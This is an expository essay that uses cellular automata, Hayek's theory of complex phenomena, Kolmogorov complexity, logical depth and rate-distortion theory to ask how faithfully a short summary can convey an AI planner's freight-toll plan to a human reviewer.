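Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, measured how much information coarse versions of cellular automata retain about the originals. They used *mutual information*, the number of bits that one pattern reveals about another. Rule 162 produced about 4.35 bits of variety in a stretch of six cells. An exact coarse version of it, rule 128, captured 0.28 of those bits after four coarse steps and 0.09 after ten. Rule 170, a coarse version that sometimes makes mistakes, captured 1.88 bits after four steps and 1.83 after ten, because it followed diagonal stripes that persist in the original pattern.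 Rule 128 followed only features that soon died out.

Weeks and colleagues conclude that a valid coarse version is much easier to find than a good one. This also suggests that Israeli and Goldenfeld's requirement of exactness is wrong for the reviewer. A rough estimate of night traffic outside the hospital would be more useful than a guaranteed prediction of something nobody asked about.

### Does simplicity grow with scale?

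Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly every automaton becomes simple at a large enough scale. An automaton's rule for blocks of *N* cells can be written as a table that lists what the middle block becomes for each pattern of 3*N* cells. This table has eight bits for single cells, 16,384 for blocks of four, and nearly 15 million for blocks of seven. Yet a short program can generate all of these tables from the original eight bits.

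The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Israeli and Goldenfeld divide this by the length of the object, and for these tables the ratio falls towards zero as the blocks grow. The large tables are therefore full of regularities, and Israeli and Goldenfeld think these make consistent mappings likely.

Their results support part of this. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a two-color coarse version. Block versions of elementary rules have four colors, so for comparison they tried random four-color rules, and only about one in 16 million had a two-color coarse version. They also built random tables containing a limited amount of information. The less information a table contained, the more often they found a mapping, and they nearly always found one for the tables with the least information. This held even when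 they required half of the blocks to map to black and half to white, which rules out the trick with 01010. Many of these automata had complex behavior.

Later results on the elementary rules are mixed. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the share of rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size, as the argument predicts. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for coarse versions that are themselves elementary rules, in blocks of up to seven cells. The same 16 rules still had none. Blocks of five and six gave 56 new results, but for about 30 rules, including rule 110, the new coarse version was all white or all black. For another 12 it was rule 204, under which nothing ever changes. Blocks of seven gave no new pairs of rules.

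Almost every automaton probably has a coarse version at some scale, but the best evidence is for a trivial one, rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested 10,000 random automata for each combination of block size and number of colors. As the blocks grew, the share of automata with at least one block that can never reappear approached 100%, and any automaton with such a block can be reduced to rule 0.

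A rule that contains little information can still behave in a complicated way. Rule 110 fits in eight bits and can run any program. The information that makes its behavior complicated is in the starting row, and grouping the cells into blocks doesn't remove it. Similarly, the freight network would be hard to predict even if all the hauliers followed much the same simple rule, such as taking the cheapest route that arrives on time, because thousands of them have different loads, contracts and destinations.

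### What chaos leaves behind

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more general reason to expect short summaries. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away" in space or time. Wentworth claims that such summaries usually contain very few quantities, because chaos erases all other information.

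Balls stand in a line, ten diameters apart, on a billiard table without friction. A player aims the first ball along the line, but is off by a thousandth of a degree. It hits the second ball slightly off center, so the second ball's direction is off by about ten times as much. The error grows in the same way with each collision. After four collisions it is several degrees, and the fifth ball misses the sixth. Soon nobody can predict where any ball will be. But collisions without friction don't change the total energy, so someone who knew it to within 1% at the start will still know it that precisely after a million collisions.

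In a gas, the quantities that survive in this way are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, and these determine the pressure and temperature. The other information still exists in principle, because the molecules' motion is deterministic and reversible, but it ends up spread over differences in position and speed too small to measure. Wentworth thinks most systems are like this, and that people and AI systems will therefore tend to arrive at the same concepts. How many quantities survive in a given system is an empirical question.

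This is the strongest version of the view, because it explains why the planner might have nothing more to report. If chaos makes it impossible to predict from today's traffic what will happen on the hospital road in the third winter, neither a longer summary nor a bigger computer would help. The planner could give only a probability. The summary would still not be faithful, since full knowledge of the consequences might change the reviewer's decision, but nobody would have the missing information.

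It is less clear how well the argument applies to a regional economy. Information about a molecule's position disappears almost at once in a gas, whereas people work hard to keep things as they are. A ten-year lease on a warehouse still determines where lorries go in year nine, and companies employ lawyers to enforce it. If thousands of such facts persist, the summary of what matters "far away" could be very long.

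The choice of summary may also depend on who wants it. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, raised this question with Wentworth, using pressure as the example. Pressure is a good summary for someone with a gauge or a piston. The quantities that remain predictable despite chaos are useful to the official only if the decision depends on them.

Later work by Wentworth makes the idea more precise. Suppose 1,000 hauliers each decide independently, with the same unknown probability, whether to use the night trains. Watching 500 of them is enough to estimate that probability to within a few percentage points. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the other 500 from the choices of the first 500. The probability therefore summarizes what the two groups have in common. With only three hauliers, no such summary would exist, because we can learn very little about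 the probability from one or two choices.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that when two agents make the same predictions about their surroundings, conditions of this kind guarantee that one agent's summary variables can be translated into the other's. This would help a planner explain itself to an official in terms the official understands. But the official needs a summary because the planner can predict things the official cannot, so the assumption that they make the same predictions is demanding.

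*A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* credits Wentworth with good intuitions but finds his technical ideas unimpressive. The discussion also includes an admission that extending the results to finite approximations was harder than expected. The theorems in *Natural Latents* tolerate small errors in their conditions, which answers part of this criticism.

### When a large-scale description is self-contained

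Wentworth's argument gives a reason to expect good macro-variables, but a planner also needs a way to test a particular one. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, provide such a test. Let *X* be the micro-state and *Z* a macro-variable calculated from it. They call *Z* *informationally closed* if

*I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)*,

where *I* is mutual information. In words, someone who knows the history of the macro-variable can predict its future as well as someone who knows every detail of the system.

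Their example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule has a fixed probability of moving to the other chamber. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion possible arrangements, but only 41 possible values for the number in the left chamber. If that number is 30, the chance that the next molecule chosen is on the left is 30 in 40, whichever 30 molecules they are. The probabilities of future values therefore depend only on the current number, so a simulation that tracks only that number is exact.

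The same can happen in models of people. Rosas and colleagues discuss a simulation of refugees who move between places with probabilities that depend on where they are. Under certain conditions, the counts of people in each place are closed, so they can be predicted without simulating individuals. If the freight network worked like this, a planner could replace the positions of 50,000 lorries with, say, 200 counts, one for each depot and stretch of road.

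This requires lorries in the same place to be interchangeable. If a third of the drivers refuse to use the night trains, the planner needs two numbers for each place. If every driver has different habits, the planner needs about as many numbers as there are drivers, so the summary saves nothing. The numbers also may not remain closed once the planner starts setting tolls, because Rosas and colleagues can guarantee closure only when the data include everything that drives the system.

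Closure can be trivial, just as rule 0 is trivially predictable. A summary that assigns the number 1 to every possible state is perfectly closed. Rosas and colleagues illustrate the difference between trivial and informative closure with two elementary rules on a ring of cells. Under rule 60, the number of black cells is always even after the first step, so we learn nothing about the starting row from it. Under rule 150, whether the number is odd or even never changes, so one bit of information about the starting row lasts forever. They therefore also examine what a closed level computes, which allows them to discard the trivial cases.

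They compare a self-contained level to software, because the result of adding two numbers on a computer doesn't depend on what individual electrons are doing. But software can be irreducible too. A program that runs rule 30 is independent of the electrons in this sense, yet nobody knows a quick way to find its millionth center cell. Similarly, 200 traffic numbers might be self-contained and there might still be no shortcut for predicting them. The planner would then have to work through ten years one day at a time, although a computer could do this almost instantly.

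## Hayek's view that only kinds of outcome can be predicted

A freight network depends on many facts, each known to only one person, such as which customer is about to leave a haulier, which driver will refuse to work nights, or how late a delivery can be before the factory complains. Hayek thought nobody could ever collect facts of this kind, and that economists can therefore predict only general patterns.

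Hayek developed this view over two decades. In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) he argued that philosophers had taken nearly all their ideas about scientific method from classical physics, and that other sciences may need different methods because their subject matter is different, not because they are less advanced. He extended the view in *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964) and applied it to inflation and unemployment in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974).

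### Counting variables

Hayek measured complexity by the minimum number of distinct variables a model needs to reproduce a system's characteristic pattern, not by the number of parts in the system. By this measure a liter of air is simple, because Boyle's law needs only pressure and volume. A competitive market is complex, because competition has its usual effects only if a fairly large number of people take part.

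Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, objects that the number of variables explains little. Even very elementary structures can have many variables, and a system's behavior comes from the way its parts are connected. Cellular automata support this objection. If rule 128 and rule 110 are each run on a row of 300 cells, each cell's next state depends on the same neighbors under both rules, but only rule 128 is easy to predict.

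Hayek could reply that rule 128 counts as simple because a good model of it needs only a few variables, the positions and lengths of the black stretches. But then we can't tell how complex a system is until we have found the best model of it. Someone who had never noticed the shrinking black stretches would think rule 128 needed 300 variables. An economy may look complex for the same reason.

### Explanations without the numbers

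People can understand how a kind of outcome comes about without being able to work out any particular case. Hayek called this an *explanation of the principle*, and he called the predictions it supports *pattern predictions*. His best example was natural selection. Nobody can use Darwin's theory to work out which species will live on an island in a million years. But the theory does rule some things out, and Hayek pointed out that biologists would have to give it up if horses began giving birth to winged foals.

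Hayek's main example from economics was the system of equations that Léon Walras introduced in the nineteenth century to relate the prices and quantities of all goods. Anyone who could fill in all the numbers could calculate every price. Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of this theory, thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could obtain those numbers. Hayek traced this view back to Spanish scholars of the sixteenth century, who held that only God could know the mathematical price of a thing.

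A single market is enough to show what the equations can do without numbers. Suppose that when space for one container on the night trains costs *p*, hauliers want *a − bp* spaces and the railway offers *c + dp*, where *b* and *d* are positive. The two are equal when

*p = (a − c)/(b + d)*.

A higher road toll makes hauliers want more train space at any given price, so *a* rises. The formula shows that the price of train space then rises and more containers go by rail. We can predict this without knowing any of the four numbers.

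How many more containers go by rail, though, depends on *b* and *d*. If the toll makes hauliers want 100 more spaces at the old price, the number of containers on the trains rises by 100*d*/(*b + d*). With *b* = 1 and *d* = 4 that is 80 containers, and with *b* = 4 and *d* = 1 it is 20. If the trains are already full, *d* is zero and the toll moves no containers to rail. So even "higher tolls push freight towards rail" is true only when *d* is above zero, and a good summary would include that condition.

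Scheall (2015), in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, quotes a postscript in which Hayek warns against treating a measured figure, such as the 80, as a law. In a complex system, he argues, a relation between two variables holds only for one set of values of all the others, so he considers the whole set of equations the only generally valid statement.

### Why averages do not fill the gap

Physicists cannot track every molecule either, so they use statistics. Hayek argued that this works only for what the mathematician Warren Weaver had called *unorganized complexity*, such as the gas with two chambers, where a count is enough. In *organized complexity* the result also depends on how the individual parts are connected, which a count leaves out.

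In a hypothetical example, two towns have ten haulage firms each. In the first, every firm rents its own warehouse, and each warehouse has a one in ten chance of closing in a given year, independently of the others. In the second, all ten firms share one warehouse with the same chance of closing. On average, one firm a year loses its warehouse in each town. But the chance that all ten firms lose their warehouse in the same year is one in ten billion in the first town and one in ten in the second.

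A statistician could fix this by recording which firms share a warehouse. Hayek complained that statistics deals with large numbers by treating the individuals as if they were unconnected. That is true of simple averages but not of statistics in general, since many methods estimate how strongly things depend on one another. The remaining difficulty is practical, because hauliers also share drivers, customers, lenders and repair shops, and the planner would have to know which of these links matter before deciding what to record.

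Hayek thought economists had made a harmful mistake of this kind. In the decades before 1974, many of them believed governments could keep unemployment low by keeping total spending high enough. Hayek thought unemployment came from a mismatch between what people wanted to buy and where labor was employed. If shipyards cut 1,000 jobs while hospitals advertise 1,000, total demand for labor hasn't changed, but 1,000 shipbuilders may be out of work until they retrain or move. More spending might preserve the shipyard jobs for a while, but Hayek expected them to disappear as soon as the extra spending stopped.

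He also thought economists preferred the simpler theory because total spending and total employment are easy to measure, while nobody can measure how far thousands of wages and prices are from the levels that would match workers to jobs. As a result, there can be better "scientific" evidence for a false theory than for a true one. Similarly, an official who reads a consequence summary may give too little weight to the effect of a busy road on a small town, because that effect may get only a score or a few words, while journey times come with figures in minutes and money.

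Lovasz (2023), in *F. A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer*, illustrates this with keyboards. Typing contests suggest that people type faster on the Dvorak layout than on QWERTY, but they can't show that Dvorak is better overall, because speed is only one of the things that matter. Lovasz also claims that for complex systems "statistics prove nothing" and that social laws don't exist. These claims are too strong. Containers that don't fit on the night trains will have to go by road or wait, and that is a simple fact about a social system. Hayek himself saw a great advantage in using equations to describe patterns, but he objected to the hope of finding the numerical values to put in them.

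### Missing facts or missing computation

Hayek illustrated the problem with a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict who would win. We can't know these things, so the result is beyond scientific prediction. But someone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which game this is, and what kinds of actions to expect and not expect from the players.

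Hayek wrote that once someone had all the facts, "with the help of modern computers it should be easy enough" to derive a prediction. Wolfram thinks the calculation can be hard even then. Rule 30 has only this difficulty, since no facts are missing and there is still no known shortcut for the calculation.

Hayek was probably too optimistic about calculating equilibrium prices. Computer scientists have since shown that finding these prices is very likely intractable in the worst case for some kinds of market. Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't show that the prices in any actual market are intractable to find.

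A planner with all the facts but no shortcut can run a long simulation and report the result in one line, for example that the hospital road will close in year three. The reviewer could not check this without another long simulation, but the line could still be true. If the facts are missing, the planner can't honestly write that line. It can still write that freight will move to rail until the trains are full, and that warehouses will tend to move towards the cheaper road. A summary longer than two pages would not help, because the planner has nothing more to report.

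On Hayek's view, a very exact figure should therefore make the reviewer suspicious. If a summary predicts 912 lorries a night past the hospital in year seven, somebody has probably guessed the missing details. Hayek preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false. That is good advice about what to believe, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. An official who would reject any plan that cuts the town off from its hospital can't decide knowing only that some roads will become busier.

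Hayek also concluded that governments should plan like gardeners, who provide good conditions and let the plants grow, rather than like craftsmen, who shape an object directly. He thought this because governments know and control only some of the circumstances that matter. By this standard the freight plan looks like a craftsman's, since it fixes 7,200 tolls up to ten years in advance.

### Can a pattern prediction fail?

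Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and he preferred theories that are easier to refute. The claim that a planet moves in a circle is easier to refute than the claim that it moves in an ellipse, because fewer measurements are needed. Pattern predictions do badly by this standard, because a prediction like "some towns will gain" will come true under almost any plan.

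Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can fail. For example, he wrote that his theory of unemployment would be false if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not lead to unemployment. But he also wrote that economists cannot test statistically whether wrong relative prices cause unemployment, because nobody can measure how far prices are from the right ones. If wages rose and unemployment didn't, a defender could always suggest that other circumstances had changed.

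His lecture also contained a fairly definite prediction that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. When US inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, unemployment rose above 10%. This correct pattern prediction is only weak evidence for Hayek's theory, because many economists who disagreed with him about the cause of unemployment also expected it to rise when governments brought inflation down.

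Mihnea Moldoveanu, introducing a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena*, describes Hayek as offering a choice between theories that are easy to test and theories that give insight into complex systems. Moldoveanu doubts that the choice is so strict. Researchers who study chaos also predict patterns, such as whether a system will be orderly or chaotic, but they can often turn the pattern into a number, such as the point at which order breaks down, and test that.

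In Rule 184, the model of one-lane traffic, some cars will keep having to wait if cars fill more than half the road. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense because it doesn't mention any particular car. But it contains a threshold, and a single count on a ring road could refute it. A planner could often include a threshold too. "The coast road will get busier" is nearly useless, while "queues will form on the coast road once it carries more than 2,000 lorries a day" gives the reviewer something to check in the first year.

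Scheall places all predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how much they rule out. A prediction of degree 1 rules out every event except one, and one of degree 0 rules out nothing. For example, if the 3,800 containers a night that don't fit on the trains each go by one of two roads, there are 3,801 ways to divide them. "Most will take the coast road" rules out 1,901 of these, and "exactly 2,600 will take the coast road" rules out 3,800.

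Scheall argues that any prediction with a degree above 0 is falsifiable in a reasonable sense, since it rules out some possible observation. No observation refutes a theory conclusively, even in physics, because someone can always blame the instruments. This is a good defense of pattern predictions as science, but the reviewer needs a prediction that rules out the futures in which approval would be a mistake, and a prediction might have a high degree without ruling them out.

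### When the theory is incomplete too

Hayek usually wrote as if economists had the right equations and lacked only the numbers. Scheall calls this lack of numbers the *data problem*, and argues that Hayek's own view implies a *theory problem* as well. The equations may omit relevant variables or the connections between them. In that case, even someone with perfect data could not derive a full prediction.

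Hayek came close to admitting this in a 1956 essay, where he wrote that almost any event in society involves several disciplines, and that all the science we can apply to it will be only a small part of what our opinions rest on. In the early 1930s he had made a similar complaint about his rival John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Money* he criticized for having no theory of capital. Keynes accepted that a perfected theory would include one, but thought his own was adequate for his purposes.

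If we remove one variable from a complete theory, we lose at least one part of the pattern. Scheall calls what is left a *partial pattern prediction*. Suppose the planner knows the position of every lorry but has no variable for rents. It may correctly predict that freight will move to the coast road, but miss that warehouses will then outbid the families who live beside the road. The summary would not mention housing, and nothing in its two pages would show the reviewer the omission.

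It is also unclear which problem a planner should work on first. Scheall compares a theory that has all the variables but no data with one that has few variables and complete data. The first gives the whole pattern without details, and the second gives part of the pattern in full detail. He argues that which theory rules out more depends on the case, because some variables matter far more than others.

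The theory problem weakens the contrast between economics and physics. Scheall remarks that all sciences lack some data and some theory, and that Hayek knew there was no sharp line between simple and complex subjects. So we need experiments and past forecasts to find out how much anyone can predict about freight, because Hayek's general argument can't settle it.

### Planning by computer

Economists have argued for about a century over whether planners lack facts or calculations. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist who later influenced Hayek, argued that a socialist state without markets for machines and land would have no prices for them, and so couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest. Some economists replied that a planning board could calculate the prices from equations like Walras's. In the 1930s Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, proposed that the board instead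 announce prices, then raise them for goods that ran short and lower them for goods that piled up. Thirty years later Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

Lange was right about the arithmetic, at least for simple equations. The fastest supercomputers can solve a million linear equations in a million unknowns in about a second, since this takes somewhat under 10^18 operations. But Hayek had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the problem was that nobody has the numbers that go into the equations. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody discovers a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, though few of them know why. The price spreads the effect of the closure or the new use, which the planner may never hear about.

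Machine learning is a better challenge to Hayek than Lange's computer was, because it addresses the problem of missing facts. Phones, toll gates and electronic payments now record many things that only a haulier or a shopkeeper used to know. Machine learning also doesn't need the right equations, because it finds patterns in examples. Hayek argued that statistics about a population of computers would teach us little unless we knew the programs they were running. But a neural network can often learn to predict what a program will do from enough examples of its inputs and outputs, if the program has some regularity.

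It may even pick up knowledge that people can't put into words. Fiori distinguishes dispersed knowledge, which consists of many separate facts, from *inarticulate* knowledge, which consists of habits and ways of thinking that people use without being aware of them. A driver may be unable to explain how she chooses a route in bad weather, but records of 500 trips might predict her next choice.

Other facts don't exist until somebody has to make a decision. A haulier may not know whether he would pay an €18 toll to keep a particular customer until he faces that choice. Hayek compared competition to a voyage of exploration, in which nobody knows beforehand what information will matter. Records of past choices can help to predict similar ones. They are much less useful for predicting how people will respond to a new kind of warehouse, or to a toll far above any that drivers have paid, and a ten-year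 plan is likely to involve both.

Defenders of planning often point out that large retailers plan the movement of millions of goods without using prices inside the company. This shows that planning on a large scale can work. But these companies buy and sell at market prices, which give them some of the information Hayek cared about. Planning a whole economy with no outside prices would be harder.

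Lovasz makes the stronger claim that no advance in data science could remove Hayek's limit. The argument relies on Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952), which holds that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. No mind is as complex as its whole environment, so no mind, human or artificial, can fully explain that environment. *Granice wyjaśnienia* (2013), a Polish study of Hayek's reasoning, broadly approves of it but stresses that it rests on very strong assumptions.

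Even if we accept its assumptions, the argument rules out only a complete explanation. A pressure gauge can be far simpler than the gas it measures because it doesn't have to track individual molecules. Likewise, a planner simpler than the regional economy might still predict total emissions well. The argument is stronger when the planner has to predict others like itself. If every haulier uses an AI system to respond to the tolls, the planner is no longer much more complex than the people and machines it has to predict.

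The freight plan changes some prices and lets the hauliers decide what to do, so it already uses much of their knowledge and is not central planning in Lange's sense. From Hayek's point of view, its weakness is that it fixes the tolls years before the relevant facts exist. The planner could instead propose a rule, for example that each toll rises by 5% after any month with long queues and falls by 5% after any month without them, up to a maximum of €20. The official could understand this rule in a minute. Nobody would know in advance the toll on a given road in year seven, but the official would know how it would be set and that it could not exceed €20.

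The hospital road needs something stricter, because there the official cares about a particular outcome. The plan could limit it to 100 lorries a night and enforce the limit with a barrier. The official would then know roughly what will happen on that road without anyone predicting it. The lorries the barrier turns away will have to go elsewhere, though, and the planner may not know which town they will pass through.

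## How much a short summary must lose

The rule that moves each toll up or down by 5% a month fits in one sentence. That sentence and ten years of traffic records determine all 7,200 tolls, but someone still has to do the arithmetic to find them. Irreducibility is about how much arithmetic that takes, whereas the argument against short summaries concludes that the sentence has to be longer. To see whether a limit on work implies a limit on length, we need a way to measure each.

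### Long outcomes with short descriptions

We can measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. Choosing a different universal computer to run the programs changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length lets one computer imitate the other.

Most long strings have no short description. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a description that saves more than ten bits. A record of 10,000 coin tosses will almost certainly take about 10,000 bits, however cleverly somebody describes it.

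Irreducibility puts no limit on how short an exact description of a process's outcome can be. If rule 30 starts from one black cell, the row after a billion steps has about two billion cells and would fill some 670,000 printed pages. Yet "run rule 30 from one black cell for a billion steps" describes that row completely, and a program that does this needs perhaps a few hundred bits. For any process with a fixed rule, the description has to contain only the rule, the starting state and the number of steps, and going from a billion steps to ten billion adds about three bits.

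A full account of the freight plan would also be long because it would have to include the starting state of the whole region and every outside event, such as a flood or a rise in fuel prices. Events that nothing else determines must be listed one by one, like coin tosses. These are the missing facts Hayek wrote about, so his argument gives a better reason than Wolfram's to expect a long account.

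There is no general way to prove that a long description is necessary. Charles Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe* that a string that looks random may be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time. If a planner reports that the consequences cannot fit in two pages, it may have failed to find a short description that would fit.

### The work of unpacking

Telling the official to run rule 30 for a billion steps would be accurate but useless. The run takes about 10^18 cell updates, which the fastest supercomputers could probably do within minutes, but a person doing one a second would need 32 billion years.

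Bennett, a physicist at IBM, devised logical depth, the computing time from a nearly shortest description, to measure this work. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, define it as

*depth_b(x) = the least d for which some program p prints x in d steps and |p| ≤ K(p) + b.*

Here |*p*| is the length of the program and *K(p)* is its own Kolmogorov complexity, so the condition allows at most *b* bits of padding. The number *b* is the *significance*.

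The definition limits the padding because every string has a fast program that contains the string and prints it. For the first million cells of rule 30's center column, that program is just over a million bits long and finishes almost at once. A program that runs the rule might be 500 bits long, but it needs about a trillion cell updates. An intermediate program could run the rule for the first 500,000 cells and store the other 500,000. It would do a quarter of the work of the 500-bit program but be about 500,000 bits longer. If rule 30 has no shortcut, any program that does much less work must be much longer, so the column is deep.

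A random string is shallow, because printing it literally is nearly the shortest way to produce it. A million zeros are shallow too, because a very short program prints them quickly. Even an old object can be shallow. Bennett's example is a rock, which is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate how it aged. Rule 102's distant rows are shallow when it starts from one black cell, because its shortcut produces them quickly. Rule 30's rows are only conjectured to be deep, just as the rule is only conjectured to be irreducible. Bennett constructed strings that are provably deep, but finding them by his method would take far more time and memory than any physical computer could have. Nobody has proved that a natural candidate such as the digits of pi is deep.

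Antunes and colleagues also showed that depth can depend sharply on *b*. For some strings, allowing one more bit of padding reduces the depth from a number that grows faster than any computable function to one that is easy to compute. A little extra length can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed.

### What a fast reader can recover

Bennett's *slow-growth law* states that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability if the process involves chance. If it could, we could quickly make the shallow object from its short description and then apply the process, which would give us a fast way to make the deep object from a short description, so the object wouldn't be deep. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The solution won't quickly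 turn into a culture of bacteria unless somebody adds a bacterium.

The official's afternoon is a fast process. To end it knowing something deep, such as what ten years of tolls will do to each town in the region, the official needs the results of a long computation to be in the summary or in what they already know. Instructions for getting the results are not enough. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it makes a computer run a long computation, so "run this model with these tolls" is ambitious. But that instruction can be shallow, and it contains no evidence that anyone has run the model.

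A text can contain all the answers and still be useless. Suppose we want to know which of a million programs will eventually stop. The number that stop fits in 20 bits. If we know it, we can run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The 20 bits therefore contain the answers to a million questions that no general method can settle, but there is no computable limit on how long we might have to wait for them. The full list of answers is 50,000 times longer, but we can use it immediately.

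Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, compare such a list with a random one of the same length, which contains far more information but is far less useful. They proved that any infinite sequence must be deep if access to it lets a computer solve a non-negligible share of all solvable problems within some fixed time limit. This supports Bennett's view that the list is useful because of the work stored in it.

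### Answers of one bit

The official may only want to know whether the hospital road will close. Zwirn and Delahaye pointed out that a yes-or-no answer is never deep, because "print yes" is about as short as a program can be and runs instantly. According to Bennett, depth is a reasonably stable measure only for strings with more bits than a certain basic program, typically a few thousand. A two-page summary of 6,000 characters holds up to 48,000 bits, so it can be deep as a whole, although no single line of it can.

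Depth is a property of objects. For a question, we have to count the work of computing the answer, the length of the answer and the work of checking it. Computing the color of rule 30's billionth center cell by running the rule takes around 10^18 cell updates, but stating it takes one bit. Checking it may take as much work as computing it, unless whoever found the answer also supplies a proof that is quicker to check.

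A short summary can therefore be faithful even if the economy is irreducible, as long as the planner does the computation first. What the summary must leave out depends on how many different questions it must answer.

### How length trades against error

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, is about descriptions that may contain errors. It starts from a *distortion measure* *d(x, y)*, a number for how badly a description *y* misrepresents *x*. The *rate-distortion function* gives the least number of bits that keeps the average distortion at or below a chosen level *D*:

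*R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of choosing Y for which the average of d(X, Y) is at most D.*

*I* is mutual information, as before.

Suppose the freight plan leaves each of 10,000 households better or worse off, with equal chance and independently of the others. The complete list of gainers and losers takes 10,000 bits. If 11% of the entries may be wrong, the list can be shortened to about 5,000 bits.

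We can find out by counting. For any given list of length *n*, the number of lists that differ from it in at most a share *δ* of the entries is about 2^(nH(δ)), where

*H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)).*

*H*(0.11) is almost exactly one half, so each summary is close enough to about 2^5,000 of the 2^10,000 possible lists. Covering them all takes at least 2^5,000 summaries, and identifying one of these takes 5,000 bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity* that only slightly more bits are enough, so allowing one wrong entry in nine cuts the length by about half.

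The obvious method of listing 5,000 households correctly and leaving the reader to guess the rest does much worse, with about 25% of the entries wrong. It is better to use each bit to describe several households. For example, the planner could use one bit to report whether most of a group of three households gain or lose. If the reader assumes that all three do the same, a quarter of them will be wrong on average, compared with a third if the planner reported on one household and the reader guessed the other two, and larger groups do better still.

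The same 10,000 households need very different numbers of bits depending on what the summary has to get right:

| What the summary must get right | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every household | 10,000 |
| 89% of households | about 5,000 |
| 75% of households | about 1,900 |
| 60% of households | about 300 |
| The exact number of losers | 14 |
| Whether more than half lose | 1 |

How much a summary loses depends on what we count as an error. The number of losers has 10,001 possible values, so it fits in 14 bits (2^14 is 16,384), but a reader who knows it exactly will still be wrong nearly half the time about any particular household. A list with 11% wrong entries could misreport all 1,000 households in one town and still have an acceptable average error.

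Households on the same street often gain or lose together. If this were always true, a perfect list of which households gain and which lose across 200 streets would take 200 bits.

### One plan and one outcome

Shannon's function is an average over outcomes drawn from a known probability distribution. The official has one plan, and nobody knows what distribution its consequences come from. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, argue that this is the usual situation, even when compressing a picture.

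Vereshchagin and Vitányi therefore define a rate-distortion function for a single object *x*:

*r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ }*

*C(y)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the description. If the 5,000 households in the north all gain and the 5,000 in the south all lose, one line describes the list exactly, so the function is close to zero even when no errors are allowed. For a typical list of coin tosses, the function follows Shannon's curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, within some basic constraints, it can take almost any other shape.

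Some of these shapes rule out a useful short summary. A statement such as "5,012 households lose" narrows the outcome to a set of possible lists, and identifying the actual list takes more bits. Suppose a list covers 10,000 households and its shortest description is 2,000 bits long. In a simple case, the last 8,000 households all gain and the first 2,000 follow no pattern. Stating that the last 8,000 gain takes only a few bits, so nearly all of the 2,000 bits go to specifying the first 2,000 households.

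For some 10,000-bit lists, any description shorter than 2,000 bits is no better than copying out that many entries. A 1,000-bit description, for example, leaves about 9,000 bits to specify. Yet a description of around 2,000 bits gives the whole list. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) calls these lists *antistochastic* and includes a proof that they exist. The proof eliminates every list that has a better short description and takes the first one left. Road networks don't arise this way, and there is no evidence that the consequences of real plans form lists like these.

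Rule 30's center column is a more practical example. About half of its cells are black, and nobody knows how to say much more about it in general without giving the rule. For a reader who can't run the rule, there seems to be no useful summary longer than that statement but shorter than the full list of cells.

### Nobody supplies the distortion measure

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, apply the theory to written summaries. In ordinary compression the compressed file can look like anything, because only the restored version has to resemble the original. A reader sees the summary itself, so Arda and Yener measure the distortion between the summary and the text. They then prove a lower bound. If a summarizer always shortens texts to a fraction *R* of their length and keeps the average distortion at or below *D*, then

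*R ≥ R_S(D) = min I(S; T | length of T) / (average length of T),*

where *T* is the text and *S* the summary, and the minimum is over all summarizers that keep the average distortion at or below *D*.

In Arda and Yener's small example, the text is 0000, 0001, 0011 or 0111 with equal probability, and the possible summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111. Each pairing of text and summary has a distortion from 0 to 5. The lowest possible average distortion is 0.75 with one character, 0.25 with two, and zero with three. The bound lies below all three results, as it should. They also compared the bound with popular summarizers on real texts, and none did better than it.

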